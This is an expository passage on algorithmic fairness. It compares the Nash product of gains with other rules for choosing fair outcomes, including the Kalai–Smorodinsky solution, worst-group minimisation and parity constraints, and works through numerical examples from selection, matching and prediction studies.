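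Ahmed and Ghasemi also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They grouped the people by taste into five or ten clusters and treated each cluster as one user. The Nash algorithms had the lowest regret in both cases. With five clusters they also had the least inequality and the best result for the worst-off user, but with ten clusters random favourites did slightly better on both measures. A small cluster counts as much as a large one, as with the equally weighted groups in the radio example.

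### Selecting candidates as they arrive

Some selectors must accept or reject each candidate before seeing the next. Hu, Li and Wu (2025), in *Diversity-Fair Online Selection*, give the example of recruiting a focus group that should represent many kinds of people. They treat each of *d* attributes, such as living in a rural area, as a player. A player's gain is the expected number of selected people who have the attribute, multiplied by a coefficient if some attributes matter more than others. Selecting a person with several attributes benefits several players at once.

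The recruiter has *K* places and knows how many candidates have each attribute. The order of arrival and the combinations of attributes are unknown. Hu and colleagues mainly study how to maximise the smallest gain, but they extend their analysis to Nash social welfare. Their policy guarantees a geometric mean of at least

1 / (4 × log(2*d* + 2))

of the best that a recruiter who knew every candidate in advance could achieve. With ten attributes this is about 8 per cent. It is a worst-case figure, for candidates and an order of arrival chosen to defeat the policy, and no policy can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Their guarantee for the smallest gain is only about 2 per cent with ten attributes, and it declines faster as attributes are added.

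The policy builds on an earlier *set-aside* method for public goods. It reserves half of the capacity to give every attribute a minimum and gives the rest to the candidates who add most to the product. If there are 20 places and four equally important attributes, an equal share is 5 places each.

1. If an attribute has 50 holders, the set-aside half gives each of them at least a 5 per cent chance of a place. If it has only 5 holders, each gets at least a 50 per cent chance. In both cases the attribute can expect at least 2.5 places.
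2. The policy then calculates how much an extra chance for the current candidate would add to the average logarithm of the gains. It adds up 1/(places promised so far) over the candidate's attributes and divides by four. It raises the candidate's chance until this value falls to 2 × log(2*d* + 2)/*K*, here about 0.23, or until the candidate is certain of a place.
3. A rounding procedure turns the chances into immediate decisions. It preserves each candidate's chance and never selects more than 20 people.

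An early candidate with two attributes scores (0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.2 in step 2, which does not raise their chance of a place. A candidate with three of the common attributes scores 0.3, and their chance rises from 5 to about 81 per cent. So the policy favours people who represent several attributes at once, especially attributes with few places so far.

Hu and colleagues' proof shows that the second half of the capacity is never used up, so the policy leaves some places empty on average. A real recruiter would presumably fill them, which could only increase the gains.

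A more serious limitation is that the policy multiplies expected numbers. A focus group usually meets only once, and an attribute with an expected 2.5 places may get none in the group selected. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring balance within each selected group would be a stronger standard, but they use expected numbers because the alternative is hard to compute. When the objective is to maximise the smallest gain, even approximating the best fixed group to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

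### Stable matching and three measures of fairness

Rasheed, Ghalme and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Stable Matching*, test whether maximising a product of people's gains also gives a good compromise between established fairness measures. The setting is the *stable marriage problem*, in which *n* men and *n* women each rank everyone on the other side. A matching is *stable* if no man and woman would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. The standard method, the Gale–Shapley algorithm, finds the stable matching that is best for every member of one side and worst for every member of the other. There are often other stable matchings, and researchers have proposed three measures for choosing among them:

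- the *egalitarian* measure, the sum of everyone's ranks for their partners, where a first choice counts as 0;
- *regret*, which here means the worst rank that anyone gets;
- *sex equality*, the difference between the men's total and the women's total.

Lower values are better on all three measures. The Nash product multiplies the gains of the 2*n* people, not the three measures, and each person's gain is *n* minus their partner's rank. In a market with 25 people on each side, moving someone from their last choice to their second-last doubles their gain, while moving them from their second choice to their first adds only 4 per cent. The product therefore strongly discourages very poor matches.

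Pareto-optimality for these players does not help choose among stable matchings, because they all have it. If another matching made one person better off and nobody worse off, that person and their new partner would both prefer each other to their current partners, so the original matching would not be stable.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the three-way conflict with small examples. The table shows one with five people on each side. The product column can be calculated from the preferences they list.

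| Stable matching | Sum of ranks | Difference between the sides | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the egalitarian measure | 15 | 7 | 60,000 |
| Chosen by sex equality | 16 | 2 | 72,000 |
| Chosen by the product | 15 | 3 | 96,000 |

The Nash matching does well on both measures, but this example makes it look better than it is. The market has six stable matchings, three of which tie for the lowest sum. Breaking the tie by the difference between the sides would have given the same figures as using the product. All six matchings have the same regret, since each gives somebody their last choice.

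Another of their examples has only two stable matchings. One has a sum of 9 and a worst rank of 4, and the other has a sum of 11 and a worst rank of 2. The difference between the sides is 5 in both. The second matching has the larger product (607,500 against 562,500), so here the Nash rule selects the matching with lower regret, although the first is better on the egalitarian measure.

Finding the Nash matching is feasible even in large markets. Stable matchings are connected by *rotations*, in which a cycle of couples exchange partners. Each rotation multiplies the Nash product by a fixed factor, so the effects on its logarithm are additive. An existing algorithm for the egalitarian measure can therefore find the best set of rotations, in time that grows roughly as *n*⁴. Minimising the difference between the sides is NP-hard, so Rasheed and colleagues had to list all the stable matchings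 to do it.

In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 random markets with 25 people on each side for each of four types of preferences. In one type every ranking was equally likely, and in the other three some people were more popular than others. They averaged each measure over the markets and compared the Nash matching with the best matching for each of the three measures. Those three matchings did considerably worse on the measures they did not optimise, and none of them was better than the Nash matching on more than one measure. The Nash matching was also more likely than not to do better than each of them on the measures that the other matching did not optimise.

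To compare all the measures together, Rasheed and colleagues rescaled the averages so that the best of the four methods scored 0 on each measure and the worst scored 1, then plotted each method's scores as a triangle. The Nash triangle had an area at least 93.5 per cent smaller than any other. This figure exaggerates the difference, because area depends on products of scores. If one method is best on one measure and worst on the other two, and another is 15 per cent of the way from best to worst on all three, the second method's triangle is about 93 per cent smaller. The rescaling also doesn't show how many ranks separate the best method from the worst, which could be very few.

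The study is still the most direct evidence that maximising the product of people's gains can produce a reasonable compromise between fairness measures that the product doesn't include. However, it covers only random markets and compares the Nash rule only with methods that each pursue a single measure. Minimising a weighted sum of the three measures, or applying the Nash rule to the measures themselves instead of to people, might work as well or better.

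## What a Nash-optimal policy does to parity measures

Auditors usually check measures such as demographic parity rather than the product of people's gains, so an institution that maximises Nash social welfare needs to know whether its policy would pass. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) worked this out for a selector with a fixed number of places. They found that a welfare-maximising policy can satisfy parity only under particular conditions, and that the Nash policy often selects the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than everyone else.

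### Ranking people by proportional benefit

The players in this model are individuals. Person *i* has a baseline utility *b*ᵢ if rejected and *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ if selected, both counted from zero. Selecting someone multiplies the Nash product by

(*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) / *b*ᵢ = 1 + *a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ

so the best policy ranks people by *a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ and fills the places from the top. If one person would gain 1.5 on a baseline of 2 and another would gain 1 on a baseline of 1, the product favours the second person and the sum favours the first. For any other alpha, the ranking uses ((*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)^(1−α) − *b*ᵢ^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

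To compare groups, Chen and colleagues assume that everyone in a group has the same baseline, that the protected group's baseline is lower, and that people's benefits from selection are spread evenly over a range. Within each group, the people who would benefit most are selected first. Selection continues until the last person chosen from each group has the same score, unless one group runs out first.

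The table uses the ranges of benefits from their three scenarios. The other numbers are illustrative. The protected group is a third of the population and has a baseline of 1, everyone else has a baseline of 2, and there are places for 60 per cent of people. In each pair of selection rates, the protected group's rate is second.

| Scenario | Benefits, other group | Benefits, protected group | Maximising the sum | Maximising the product |
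|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews: protected people benefit somewhat less | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1 | 75% / 31% | 57% / 67% |
| University places: some protected people benefit most of all | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | 65% / 49% | 48% / 84% |
| Mortgages: some protected people would default and be evicted | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 77% / 26% | 68% / 45% |

In the first row, if the selector takes a share *S* of the other group and *s* of the protected group, the last people chosen from these groups gain 1.5 − *S* and 1 − 0.8*s* respectively. The product is largest when (1.5 − *S*)/2 = 1 − 0.8*s*. This condition and the number of places give *S* = 0.57 and *s* = 0.67.

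The Nash policy departs from demographic parity in all three rows. It favours the protected group in the first two because a given benefit is a larger proportion of a low baseline. In the last row, it gives the protected group fewer mortgages than parity would, because a mortgage would harm one in three of them and many others would gain little. No value of alpha makes it worthwhile to give a mortgage to someone who would be harmed, so no alpha produces parity if there are mortgages for 80 per cent of people.

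In the interview scenario, the two selection rates are equal at an alpha of about 0.82. At an alpha of 2, they are 98 per cent for the protected group and 41 per cent for the other. Chen and colleagues calculate a similar alpha for parity, 0.833, and conclude that demographic parity usually represents a fairly modest concern for fairness, since it corresponds to an alpha below the Nash value of 1.

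That conclusion depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If everyone's baseline were 10 higher and the benefits stayed the same, maximising the product would select 72 per cent of the other group and 36 per cent of the protected group, because the two baselines, 12 and 11, would be proportionally much closer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant if some utilities are not positive, but doing so can reverse which group the policy favours.

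If gains were instead measured from rejection, the Nash policy would be a lottery, as it was in the 70-place example when the players were individual applicants. Every interview candidate would have a 60 per cent chance of selection, which is exact demographic parity. The protected group's selection rate could therefore be 67, 36 or 60 per cent, depending on the reference point, with the same people and the same benefits.

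### Equal opportunity and predictive parity

Chen and colleagues also consider equal opportunity, which they call equalised odds, and predictive parity. They assume that the qualified people in each group are those who benefit most from selection. In their example, 65 per cent of the other group and 50 per cent of the protected group are qualified, which makes 60 per cent of the population overall. The table applies these rates to the Nash policy for the interview scenario, again with the other group listed first.

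| Places, as a share of the population | Selection rate | Selection rate among the qualified | Selected people who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% / 42% | 26% / 83% | 100% / 100% |
| 60% | 57% / 67% | 87% / 100% | 100% / 75% |
| 80% | 80% / 81% | 100% / 100% | 82% / 62% |

When places are scarce, everyone selected is qualified, so predictive parity holds automatically. Equal opportunity holds automatically when places are plentiful, because every qualified person gets one. Equalised odds still fails in the last row, where 62 per cent of unqualified people in the protected group get a place, compared with 41 per cent in the other group.

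If there are exactly as many places as qualified people, equal opportunity and predictive parity each require the selector to choose all the qualified people and nobody else. Chen and colleagues argue that neither measure then reflects any concern for fairness beyond accuracy. The Nash policy satisfies neither, because it gives some places to unqualified people in the protected group.

A chapter in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) says this analysis shows that a suitable alpha can produce a desired degree of parity across several groups at once. However, the analysis covers only two groups and leaves the case of many groups to future research. With three groups, equal selection rates would require two equations to hold, and adjusting alpha alone will not generally satisfy both.

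### How a stricter constraint can hurt every group

A developer could train an accurate classifier and require the gap between groups to stay below a limit ε, instead of maximising welfare. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that lowering ε can make the groups worse off, as measured by the share of each group's members who receive a positive decision.

Their classifier is a *support vector machine*, which scores each person and accepts those who score above zero. Training penalises qualified people's scores below 1 and unqualified people's scores above −1. The fairness constraint limits the covariance between group membership and the score. This limit is a common substitute for demographic parity and is easier to optimise.

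Suppose the number of places in the example with 200 applicants is no longer fixed at 70. A test gives every qualified applicant 1 and every unqualified applicant −1, and the classifier's score is *w* × test + *c*. The covariance is then 0.15 × *w*. Without a constraint, training chooses *w* = 1 and *c* = 0, and the classifier accepts the 50 qualified applicants in A and the 20 in B.

1. When ε falls below 0.15, *w* has to shrink. The 130 unqualified applicants outnumber the 70 qualified ones, so the cheapest response is to keep the unqualified scores at −1 and let the qualified scores fall to 2*w* − 1.
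2. Until ε reaches 0.075, the qualified scores stay above zero. The classifier's training loss rises, but nobody's decision changes.
3. Below 0.075, the qualified scores are negative too, and the classifier rejects everyone. Both parity gaps are now zero, and both groups are worse off.

Hu and Chen describe the same pattern in general. Between certain breakpoints, tightening the constraint reduces the developer's accuracy without benefiting either group. At a breakpoint, the decision about someone changes. If it changes from acceptance to rejection, that person's group is worse off, the other group gains nothing, and the developer's loss is higher. A series of such changes can leave both groups worse off. On the Adult income data, Hu and Chen found that the groups' welfare rose and fell irregularly as they tightened the constraint.

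Their method of tracking decisions wrongly counts a qualified person as rejected as soon as the score falls below 1, although rejection begins only at zero. In the example, it would record all 70 qualified people as rejected once ε fell below 0.15. The breakpoints they plot are therefore not exactly where decisions change, and the Adult results are less reliable than they look. But the example shows that the conclusion is correct.

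With a fixed number of places, the two groups' selection rates cannot both fall, but a parity rule may still be wasteful in other ways. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that in college admissions, popular fairness definitions can lead to a student body that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than another feasible policy would produce. General measures of inequality have a similar problem. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out that the Gini index ranks costs of (3, 3) above costs of (1, 2), although both people are better off with the second.

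Maximising the product of the groups' welfare does not select a policy that is worse for every group than some alternative, as the earlier proof of Pareto-optimality shows. The proof does not rule out such a policy when the factors are parity measures, because a classifier that rejects everyone scores perfectly on both gaps.

### Two designers who disagree

Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, ask whether someone who cares about welfare could have a reason to adopt a parity constraint. They imagine a person who doesn't know which group they will belong to. If this person is averse to the risk of ending up in a badly served group, they will maximise the average of some concave function of the groups' utilities. If that function is a logarithm, this is a weighted version of Nash social welfare.

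In their example, a doctor knows only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to. Ninety per cent of group 1 needs treatment, and 90 per cent of group 0 does not. A patient's utility is 1 if the decision is right and 0 otherwise. The welfare designer treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which gives both groups an expected utility of 0.9. A designer who insists on equalised odds must treat the same share of each group, because the doctor has no other information. The groups' utilities then add up to 1, so their product is at most 0.25, compared with 0.81 for the welfare designer.

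The designers still choose different policies when the constraint is relaxed, because the welfare designer's policy has a gap of 100 percentage points between treatment rates, and any limit below that rules it out. If the rates may differ by up to 50 percentage points, the best policy treats 75 per cent of group 1 and 25 per cent of group 0. Each group's utility rises to 0.7, still below 0.9.

Liang and Lu add that the loss from the parity constraint grows as the designer cares more about fairness, but this is true of only some parity policies. Treating everyone gives the groups utilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A designer who maximises the sum considers this as good as 0.5 for each group, while one who maximises the product considers it only as good as 0.3 for each. But treating half of each group gives both 0.5, so the loss relative to 0.9 is the same however averse to inequality the designer is.

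They also prove a more general result covering demographic parity, equalised odds and its two halves. For every such constraint and every welfare designer of this kind, the welfare designer and a designer who imposes the constraint choose differently in some population. They may agree in others. For instance, if 90 per cent of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would satisfy both designers. The proof also assumes that different people are better off with different decisions, as patients are, so it does not cover jobs or loans that every applicant wants. In those cases, any conflict must come from limited places or from the decision-maker's own interests.

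Liang and Lu conclude that defenders of parity need a justification other than this kind of concern for welfare, not that parity is misguided.

### What policies on the front look like

*Fairness vs Performance* proves that every policy on the Pareto front between a decision-maker's utility and a fairness measure applies a group-specific threshold to each person's probability of being qualified. The theorem covers any fairness measure based on the groups' average utilities, including averages among only the qualified or only the selected.

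Under demographic parity, selection benefits everyone equally, and the proof is by exchange. If a policy rejects someone and selects a person from the same group who is less likely to succeed, swapping the two raises the decision-maker's utility without changing the group's welfare. Every policy on the front therefore selects all those whose probability of success is above a threshold, which may differ between groups.

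Things are different when the effect on people depends on whether they are qualified. *Fairness vs Performance* considers a treatment worth +1 to a patient who is ill and −1 to one who is healthy. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating an ill patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness objective the best policy is to treat everyone whose chance of being ill is at least one in three. The fairness objective is to reduce the difference in average welfare between two groups.

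One way to narrow that difference is to lower the welfare of the better-off group as cheaply as possible.

- Treating someone with a 10 per cent chance of being ill lowers their expected welfare by 0.8 and costs the decision-maker 0.35, or 0.44 per unit of welfare removed.
- Refusing someone with a 95 per cent chance of being ill costs 1.03 per unit.
- Refusing someone with a 60 per cent chance of being ill costs 2 per unit.

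The policies on the front therefore first treat people in the better-off group who are probably healthy. When the gap falls to 0.18, they treat that entire group. To close the gap further, they withhold treatment from the patients most likely to be ill, while treating everyone below an *upper-bound threshold*. This is levelling down, yet these policies are Pareto-optimal for the two objectives.

Predictive parity can have the same effect. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a decision-maker who must satisfy it when predicting reoffending may do best by releasing the highest-risk defendants in one group.

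Maximising Nash social welfare, with the decision-maker and the groups as players, rules out upper-bound thresholds in the treatment example. If lotteries are allowed and every player can gain, the Nash policy also maximises a weighted sum of the players' utilities with positive weights. Treating a patient benefits both the decision-maker and the patient's group more when the patient is more likely to be ill. The policy therefore never refuses a patient while treating someone from the same group who is less likely to be ill. The same holds whenever qualified people gain at least as much from selection as unqualified people do.

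The thresholds can still differ between groups, which may be illegal. Removing group membership from the data does not necessarily prevent this. *Fairness vs Performance* used the Adult data to examine an existing training method that had no access to the protected attribute. When the method reduced the gap in selection rates to 0.05, its decisions resembled those made with a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other, because other features partly revealed group membership.

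The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't describe the front between demographic parity and equal opportunity, or policies that must satisfy both parts of equalised odds.

### The case for checking parity

A welfare-maximising selector has to know how much each person would benefit, and Wang and Chen point out that nobody can observe this before the decision. Predictions based on biased records may be wrong in different ways for different groups. If a model underestimates how much a disadvantaged group benefits, a policy that equalises predicted benefits will give that group more than its true benefits justify, while a policy that maximises total predicted benefit will give it too little.

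The Nash policy can give either group the higher selection rate. In the interview scenario with places for 60 per cent, suppose the selector's model estimates the protected group's benefits at half their true value but is otherwise accurate. The protected group's selection rate falls from 67 to 31 per cent, and the other group's rises from 57 to 75 per cent. The policy is still optimal according to the model, and an institution could deliberately produce the same result by choosing its estimates.

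An outsider would struggle to prove the estimates wrong, but could easily count how many people from each group got an interview. This count doesn't depend on who was qualified, so demographic parity is a more practical check than equal opportunity on an institution that has reasons to misreport benefits, even if demographic parity describes an ideal policy poorly.

Utilities may also leave out some reasons to care about equal treatment. A group whose members are consistently rejected may reasonably object to being treated as less deserving, whatever compensation they receive. Citizens may want public institutions to apply the same standard to everyone. Hu and Chen accept that a utilitarian calculation doesn't reflect every reason to limit inequality. Someone could try to include these concerns in the utilities, but would have to put a number on them.

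These arguments support monitoring parity more strongly than imposing it as a constraint. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) sets out moral and empirical assumptions under which particular parity measures match a fair distribution, and argues that enforcing a measure often fails to produce that distribution and can harm the people it was meant to protect. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) also notes that equal selection rates, or equal rates among qualified people, can widen existing differences between groups over time. It instead limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the policy has taken effect.

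An auditor could treat a parity gap as a reason to ask for the welfare estimates behind it. If the Nash policy interviews 67 per cent of one group and 57 per cent of the other, the institution should be able to show that the first group has lower baselines or larger benefits. If it can't, its claim to be maximising welfare is a weak defence of the gap.

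## Other rules for choosing a point on the Pareto front

Maximising the product is one way to pick a point from the Pareto front. Other rules give every player the same share of its largest possible gain, protect whichever group does worst, or minimise a chosen fairness measure. People can also look at the front and choose a point themselves.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which every player gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have. On a graph of the gains, it is the point where the front meets the straight line from the reference point to the *ideal point*, where every player would have its largest gain.

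The line does not always meet the front. According to *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021), it is guaranteed to do so when there are two objectives and the front is continuous. If the front consists of separate points, one can maximise the smallest fraction instead. In the five-point example, this selects (3.25, 3.5), where the fractions are 0.36 and 0.43. Maximising the product selects the same outcome.

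The two rules also agree in the 70-place example when demographic parity and equal opportunity are the players and gains are measured from gaps of 0.30. Each gap can fall by at most 0.30, and both rules reduce both gaps to 0.15. The rules differ if gains are measured from the status quo gaps of 0.50 and 0.30. Demographic parity can then gain up to 0.50 and equal opportunity up to 0.30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in that proportion. It leaves gaps of about 0.19 and 0.11, whereas maximising the product leaves gaps of 0.25 and 0.05. The larger initial gap in demographic parity still leads to a more lenient target for it, but less so than with the product.

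*The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) recommends this rule for problems with many objectives because it finds one solution without mapping the Pareto front, which would take too many trials. Maximising the Nash product has the same advantage.

### Relative improvement in prediction models

Han and colleagues apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to groups that must share one prediction model, counting gains from their simple baseline predictor. The ideal point comes from finding the best model for each group separately. A group's *relative improvement* is

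(baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − loss of the group's own best model)

and the method chooses the model whose smallest relative improvement is largest. With two groups, under the conditions on the loss described earlier, this makes the two fractions equal.

Han and colleagues compare it with three rules that use absolute losses:

- *group DRO* minimises the largest loss;
- *maximin explained variance* maximises the smallest reduction in loss from the baseline;
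- *minimax regret* minimises the largest regret, which here means how far a group's loss exceeds that of its own best model.

In North Dakota, where age is the predictor and non-white workers have about ten times as much to gain as white workers, minimax regret leaves white workers worse off than the baseline, with −74 per cent of their possible improvement, while non-white workers get 82 per cent of theirs. The two regrets are nearly equal in absolute terms, because 174 per cent of white workers' possible improvement is about as much as 18 per cent of non-white workers'. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives both groups 57 per cent. If the two groups count equally, this makes the total reduction in loss about 16 per cent smaller than under minimax regret.

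Other states show the same pattern. In North Dakota, with education as the predictor, minimax regret gives women 58 per cent of their possible improvement and men −28 per cent. In Hawaii, with age as the predictor, it gives white workers 78 per cent and non-white workers 24 per cent. The imbalance shrinks when the model uses age, education, marital status and householder status together. In California, the ratio between the groups' possible improvements is then 1.22 for sex and 1.14 for race, but in North Dakota it is still 0.53 and 0.32.

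These results are a good argument against comparing absolute losses when some groups are much easier to predict than others. They don't count against the product, because it doesn't depend on units either. The equal percentages follow from the definition of relative improvement, so they aren't evidence for it. Han and colleagues also prove that their rule never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models. The product's constraint on gains ensures the same.

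### A direct comparison with the product

Han and colleagues plot the Nash solution for the census data but report no numbers for it. A simplified example shows how it can differ from the points the other rules choose. Suppose a model multiplies one feature by a slope to make its prediction. The best slope is 1 for group A and 4 for group B, and each group's regret is the squared distance between the model's slope and the group's best slope. The baseline is a slope of 0, so A can gain at most 1 and B at most 16.

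| Rule | Slope | A's relative improvement | B's relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the smallest absolute gain | 1.00 | 100% | 44% |
| Maximise the product of gains | 1.29 | 92% | 54% |
| Maximise the smallest relative improvement | 1.60 | 64% | 64% |
| Minimise the largest regret | 2.50 | −125% | 86% |

Compared with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, maximising the product gives A 28 percentage points more and B 10 points less, so A's gain is 43 per cent larger and B's is 16 per cent smaller. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule takes no account of how much one group gives up to help the other. Near a slope of 1.60, A loses about four percentage points for each one B gains. Someone who thinks each group is entitled to an equal share of what is possible for it may accept that loss, but it seems large if the aim is to serve both groups well.

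The group maxima are also a problem because B reaches its maximum only at a slope of 4, which would leave A far worse off than the baseline. One could argue that B has no claim to gains that require harming A. If B's maximum came only from models that leave A no worse off than the baseline, it would be 12 instead of 16. The rule would then choose a slope of 1.45 and give A and B 79 and 60 per cent of their original maxima. The product doesn't use the maxima, so its solution would stay the same.

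### When the options grow

Adding features or switching to a more flexible model gives a developer more options, but choosing the one that maximises the product can leave a group worse off than before.

Suppose the possible gains for two groups form the convex set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). The product of the gains is largest at (0.75, 0.75). A better family of models then enlarges the set to one with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). If the first group gains *x*, the second can gain up to 1 − 0.3*x*. The product, *x* × (1 − 0.3*x*), rises until *x* = 1, so the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7).

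The second group's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.70, even though the second group could now gain more than before for any positive gain to the first group. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both groups' gains rise from 0.75 to about 0.77.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom of *individual monotonicity* rules out losses like this. It requires that if the set of options grows and one player's largest possible gain stays the same, the other player not lose. *Strong monotonicity* requires that no player ever lose when the options grow. The table adapts Han and colleagues' comparison of the rules for two groups.

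| Rule | Pareto-optimal | Unaffected by units | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Equal absolute gains | Weakly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal regret | Weakly | No | No | No | Only if the groups' maxima stay the same |

Han and colleagues list equal absolute gains as violating independence, which appears to be a mistake. Maximising the smallest gain means maximising a fixed score, so, ties aside, the option that scores highest in a large set also scores highest in any smaller set that includes it.

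The defence of the product relies on the same axiom. If we remove from the enlarged set every outcome that gives the second group more than 0.8, both (1, 0.7) and (0.77, 0.77) remain available, and the product still selects (1, 0.7). But the second group's largest possible gain falls from 1 to 0.8, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.77, 0.77) to about (0.91, 0.73). Under that solution, the second group is worse off because we removed outcomes that neither rule would have chosen.

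The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also harm a group when the options grow. Restoring the missing outcomes lowers the first group's gain from 0.91 to 0.77. Individual monotonicity permits this because the second group's maximum has changed. Han and colleagues therefore overstate the axiom when they say that it guarantees every group a benefit from a richer class of models. New features will often change both groups' maxima.

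Relying on the maxima also causes practical problems. A developer who finds a better specialised model for one group changes the compromise, even if nobody uses that model. The maxima also have to be estimated from limited data. Han and colleagues' bound on the resulting error is inversely proportional to the smallest improvement possible for any group, so it is weakest when some group has little to gain.

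With more than two groups, no rule can satisfy Pareto-optimality, symmetry, independence of units and individual monotonicity together, a result that Han and colleagues attribute to Alvin Roth. Maximising the smallest relative improvement can also produce ties, such as between fractions of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), even though the second outcome dominates the first. Han and colleagues restore Pareto-optimality by breaking such ties in favour of the larger second-smallest fraction, then the larger third-smallest, and so on. They also adopt a weaker monotonicity axiom, and they leave open how to compute the resulting solution efficiently. The Nash product needs no such changes for larger numbers of players.

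The monotonicity objection is strongest when groups have to agree to an upgrade, since a group has good reason to object to one that serves it worse. One remedy is to measure each group's gain relative to the current model. With (0.75, 0.75) as the reference point, maximising the product of gains selects about (0.79, 0.76) from the enlarged set, and both groups benefit. However, this also preserves any unfairness in the current model.

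### Protecting the worst-served group

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, treat each group's loss as an objective. Among the Pareto-optimal classifiers, they choose the one with the smallest loss for its worst-served group. The method is meant for areas such as healthcare, where the quality of the service matters most and making it worse for one group would not help another. The classifier can be used without knowing which group a person belongs to.

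Restricting the choice to the Pareto front matters because a dominated classifier can tie for the smallest worst-group loss. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, state that this cannot happen when the groups' losses are convex functions of the model's parameters, but convexity is not enough. For example, if group A's loss is always 0.3 and changing one parameter affects only group B's loss, every setting that keeps B's loss at or below 0.3 minimises the largest loss, but only the setting that is best for B is Pareto-optimal.

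Han and colleagues prove that strictly convex losses prevent the problem. With such losses, if one model dominates another, averaging their parameters gives a model with a lower loss than the dominated one for every group, so the dominated model cannot have the smallest worst-group loss.

Martinez and colleagues also show that if a Pareto-optimal classifier gives every group the same loss, their rule selects it. If there is none, every classifier with equal losses is at least as bad for each group as the one their rule selects. Policymakers who insist on equal losses can still get them by levelling down, which means making the classifier's results worse for the better-served groups.

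Narrowing the gap can also conflict with protecting the worst-served group. With three groups, a classifier with losses of (0.30, 0.25, 0.45) has a smaller gap between its highest and lowest losses than one with (0.10, 0.30, 0.40). But its worst-served group has a higher loss, 0.45 rather than 0.40, and only the second group does slightly better.

The best case for a worst-group rule is one in which losses are comparable and the worst-off have a strong moral claim to priority. It works less well when one group is simply hard to predict. Suppose the baseline loss is 0.50 for both groups, and there are two models:

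| | Loss for A | Loss for B | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.034 |
| Second model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

Minimising the largest loss selects the second model, which lowers B's loss by 0.01 but raises A's by 0.18 compared with the first. Maximising the product selects the first model. Relative improvement also selects the first model if the lowest possible losses are 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B, because that model gives A 95 per cent and B 90 per cent of their possible improvement.

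### Choosing by a fairness measure

Tanji and colleagues use a fairness measure to choose between models that are Pareto-optimal for the groups. Their method, BADR, solves two linked problems. The inner problem is to train a model that minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses. The outer problem is to find the weights for which the trained model scores best on a fairness measure that the user chooses, such as the demographic-parity gap.

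A common alternative is to add a penalty for unfairness to the overall training loss. Tanji and colleagues tried this on employment data, with men and women as the groups, and found that increasing the penalty produced models that were Pareto-dominated on the two groups' losses. BADR avoids such models by changing only the groups' weights. Some earlier reweighting methods also let the weights depend on people's outcomes, but BADR does not, because the resulting model might not be Pareto-optimal for the groups.

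The table gives average test results over 102 classification datasets and four regression datasets, each split in ten ways. The fairness measure was a form of individual fairness for classification and demographic parity for regression. Lower is better for both unfairness and prediction error.

| Method | Classification accuracy | Unfairness | Regression error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
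| BADR | 0.763 | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.87 |
| Equal weights for groups | 0.764 | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| Weights inversely proportional to group size | 0.763 | 0.347 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Smallest worst-group loss | 0.763 | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.07 |
| Fairest model trained on one group | 0.759 | 0.318 | 2.68 | 1.02 |

BADR's unfairness was 13 per cent lower than the worst-group rule's for classification and 19 per cent lower for regression, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its lower unfairness is unsurprising, since only BADR optimised that measure over all possible weights. Tanji and colleagues did not include the Nash solution in the comparison.

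The last row shows that training on only one group gave the second-lowest unfairness on both tasks. A model can therefore do well on a fairness measure, and be on or near the front, while giving one group's loss no weight. If every group can gain, maximising the product of the groups' gains never selects a model that leaves one of them at its reference point.

BADR can also have too little room to improve fairness. In the 70-place example, giving 50 places to A and 20 to B makes no mistakes about either group, so it dominates every other selection on the groups' error rates. The front consists of that one point, so BADR can't reduce the demographic-parity gap below 0.30. Trading some accuracy for demographic parity would require a different set of objectives.

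The search can end at a local optimum because unfairness often rises and falls several times along the front. Tanji and colleagues' convergence proof covers only strongly convex losses, such as those of regularised logistic regression, so it does not apply to neural networks.

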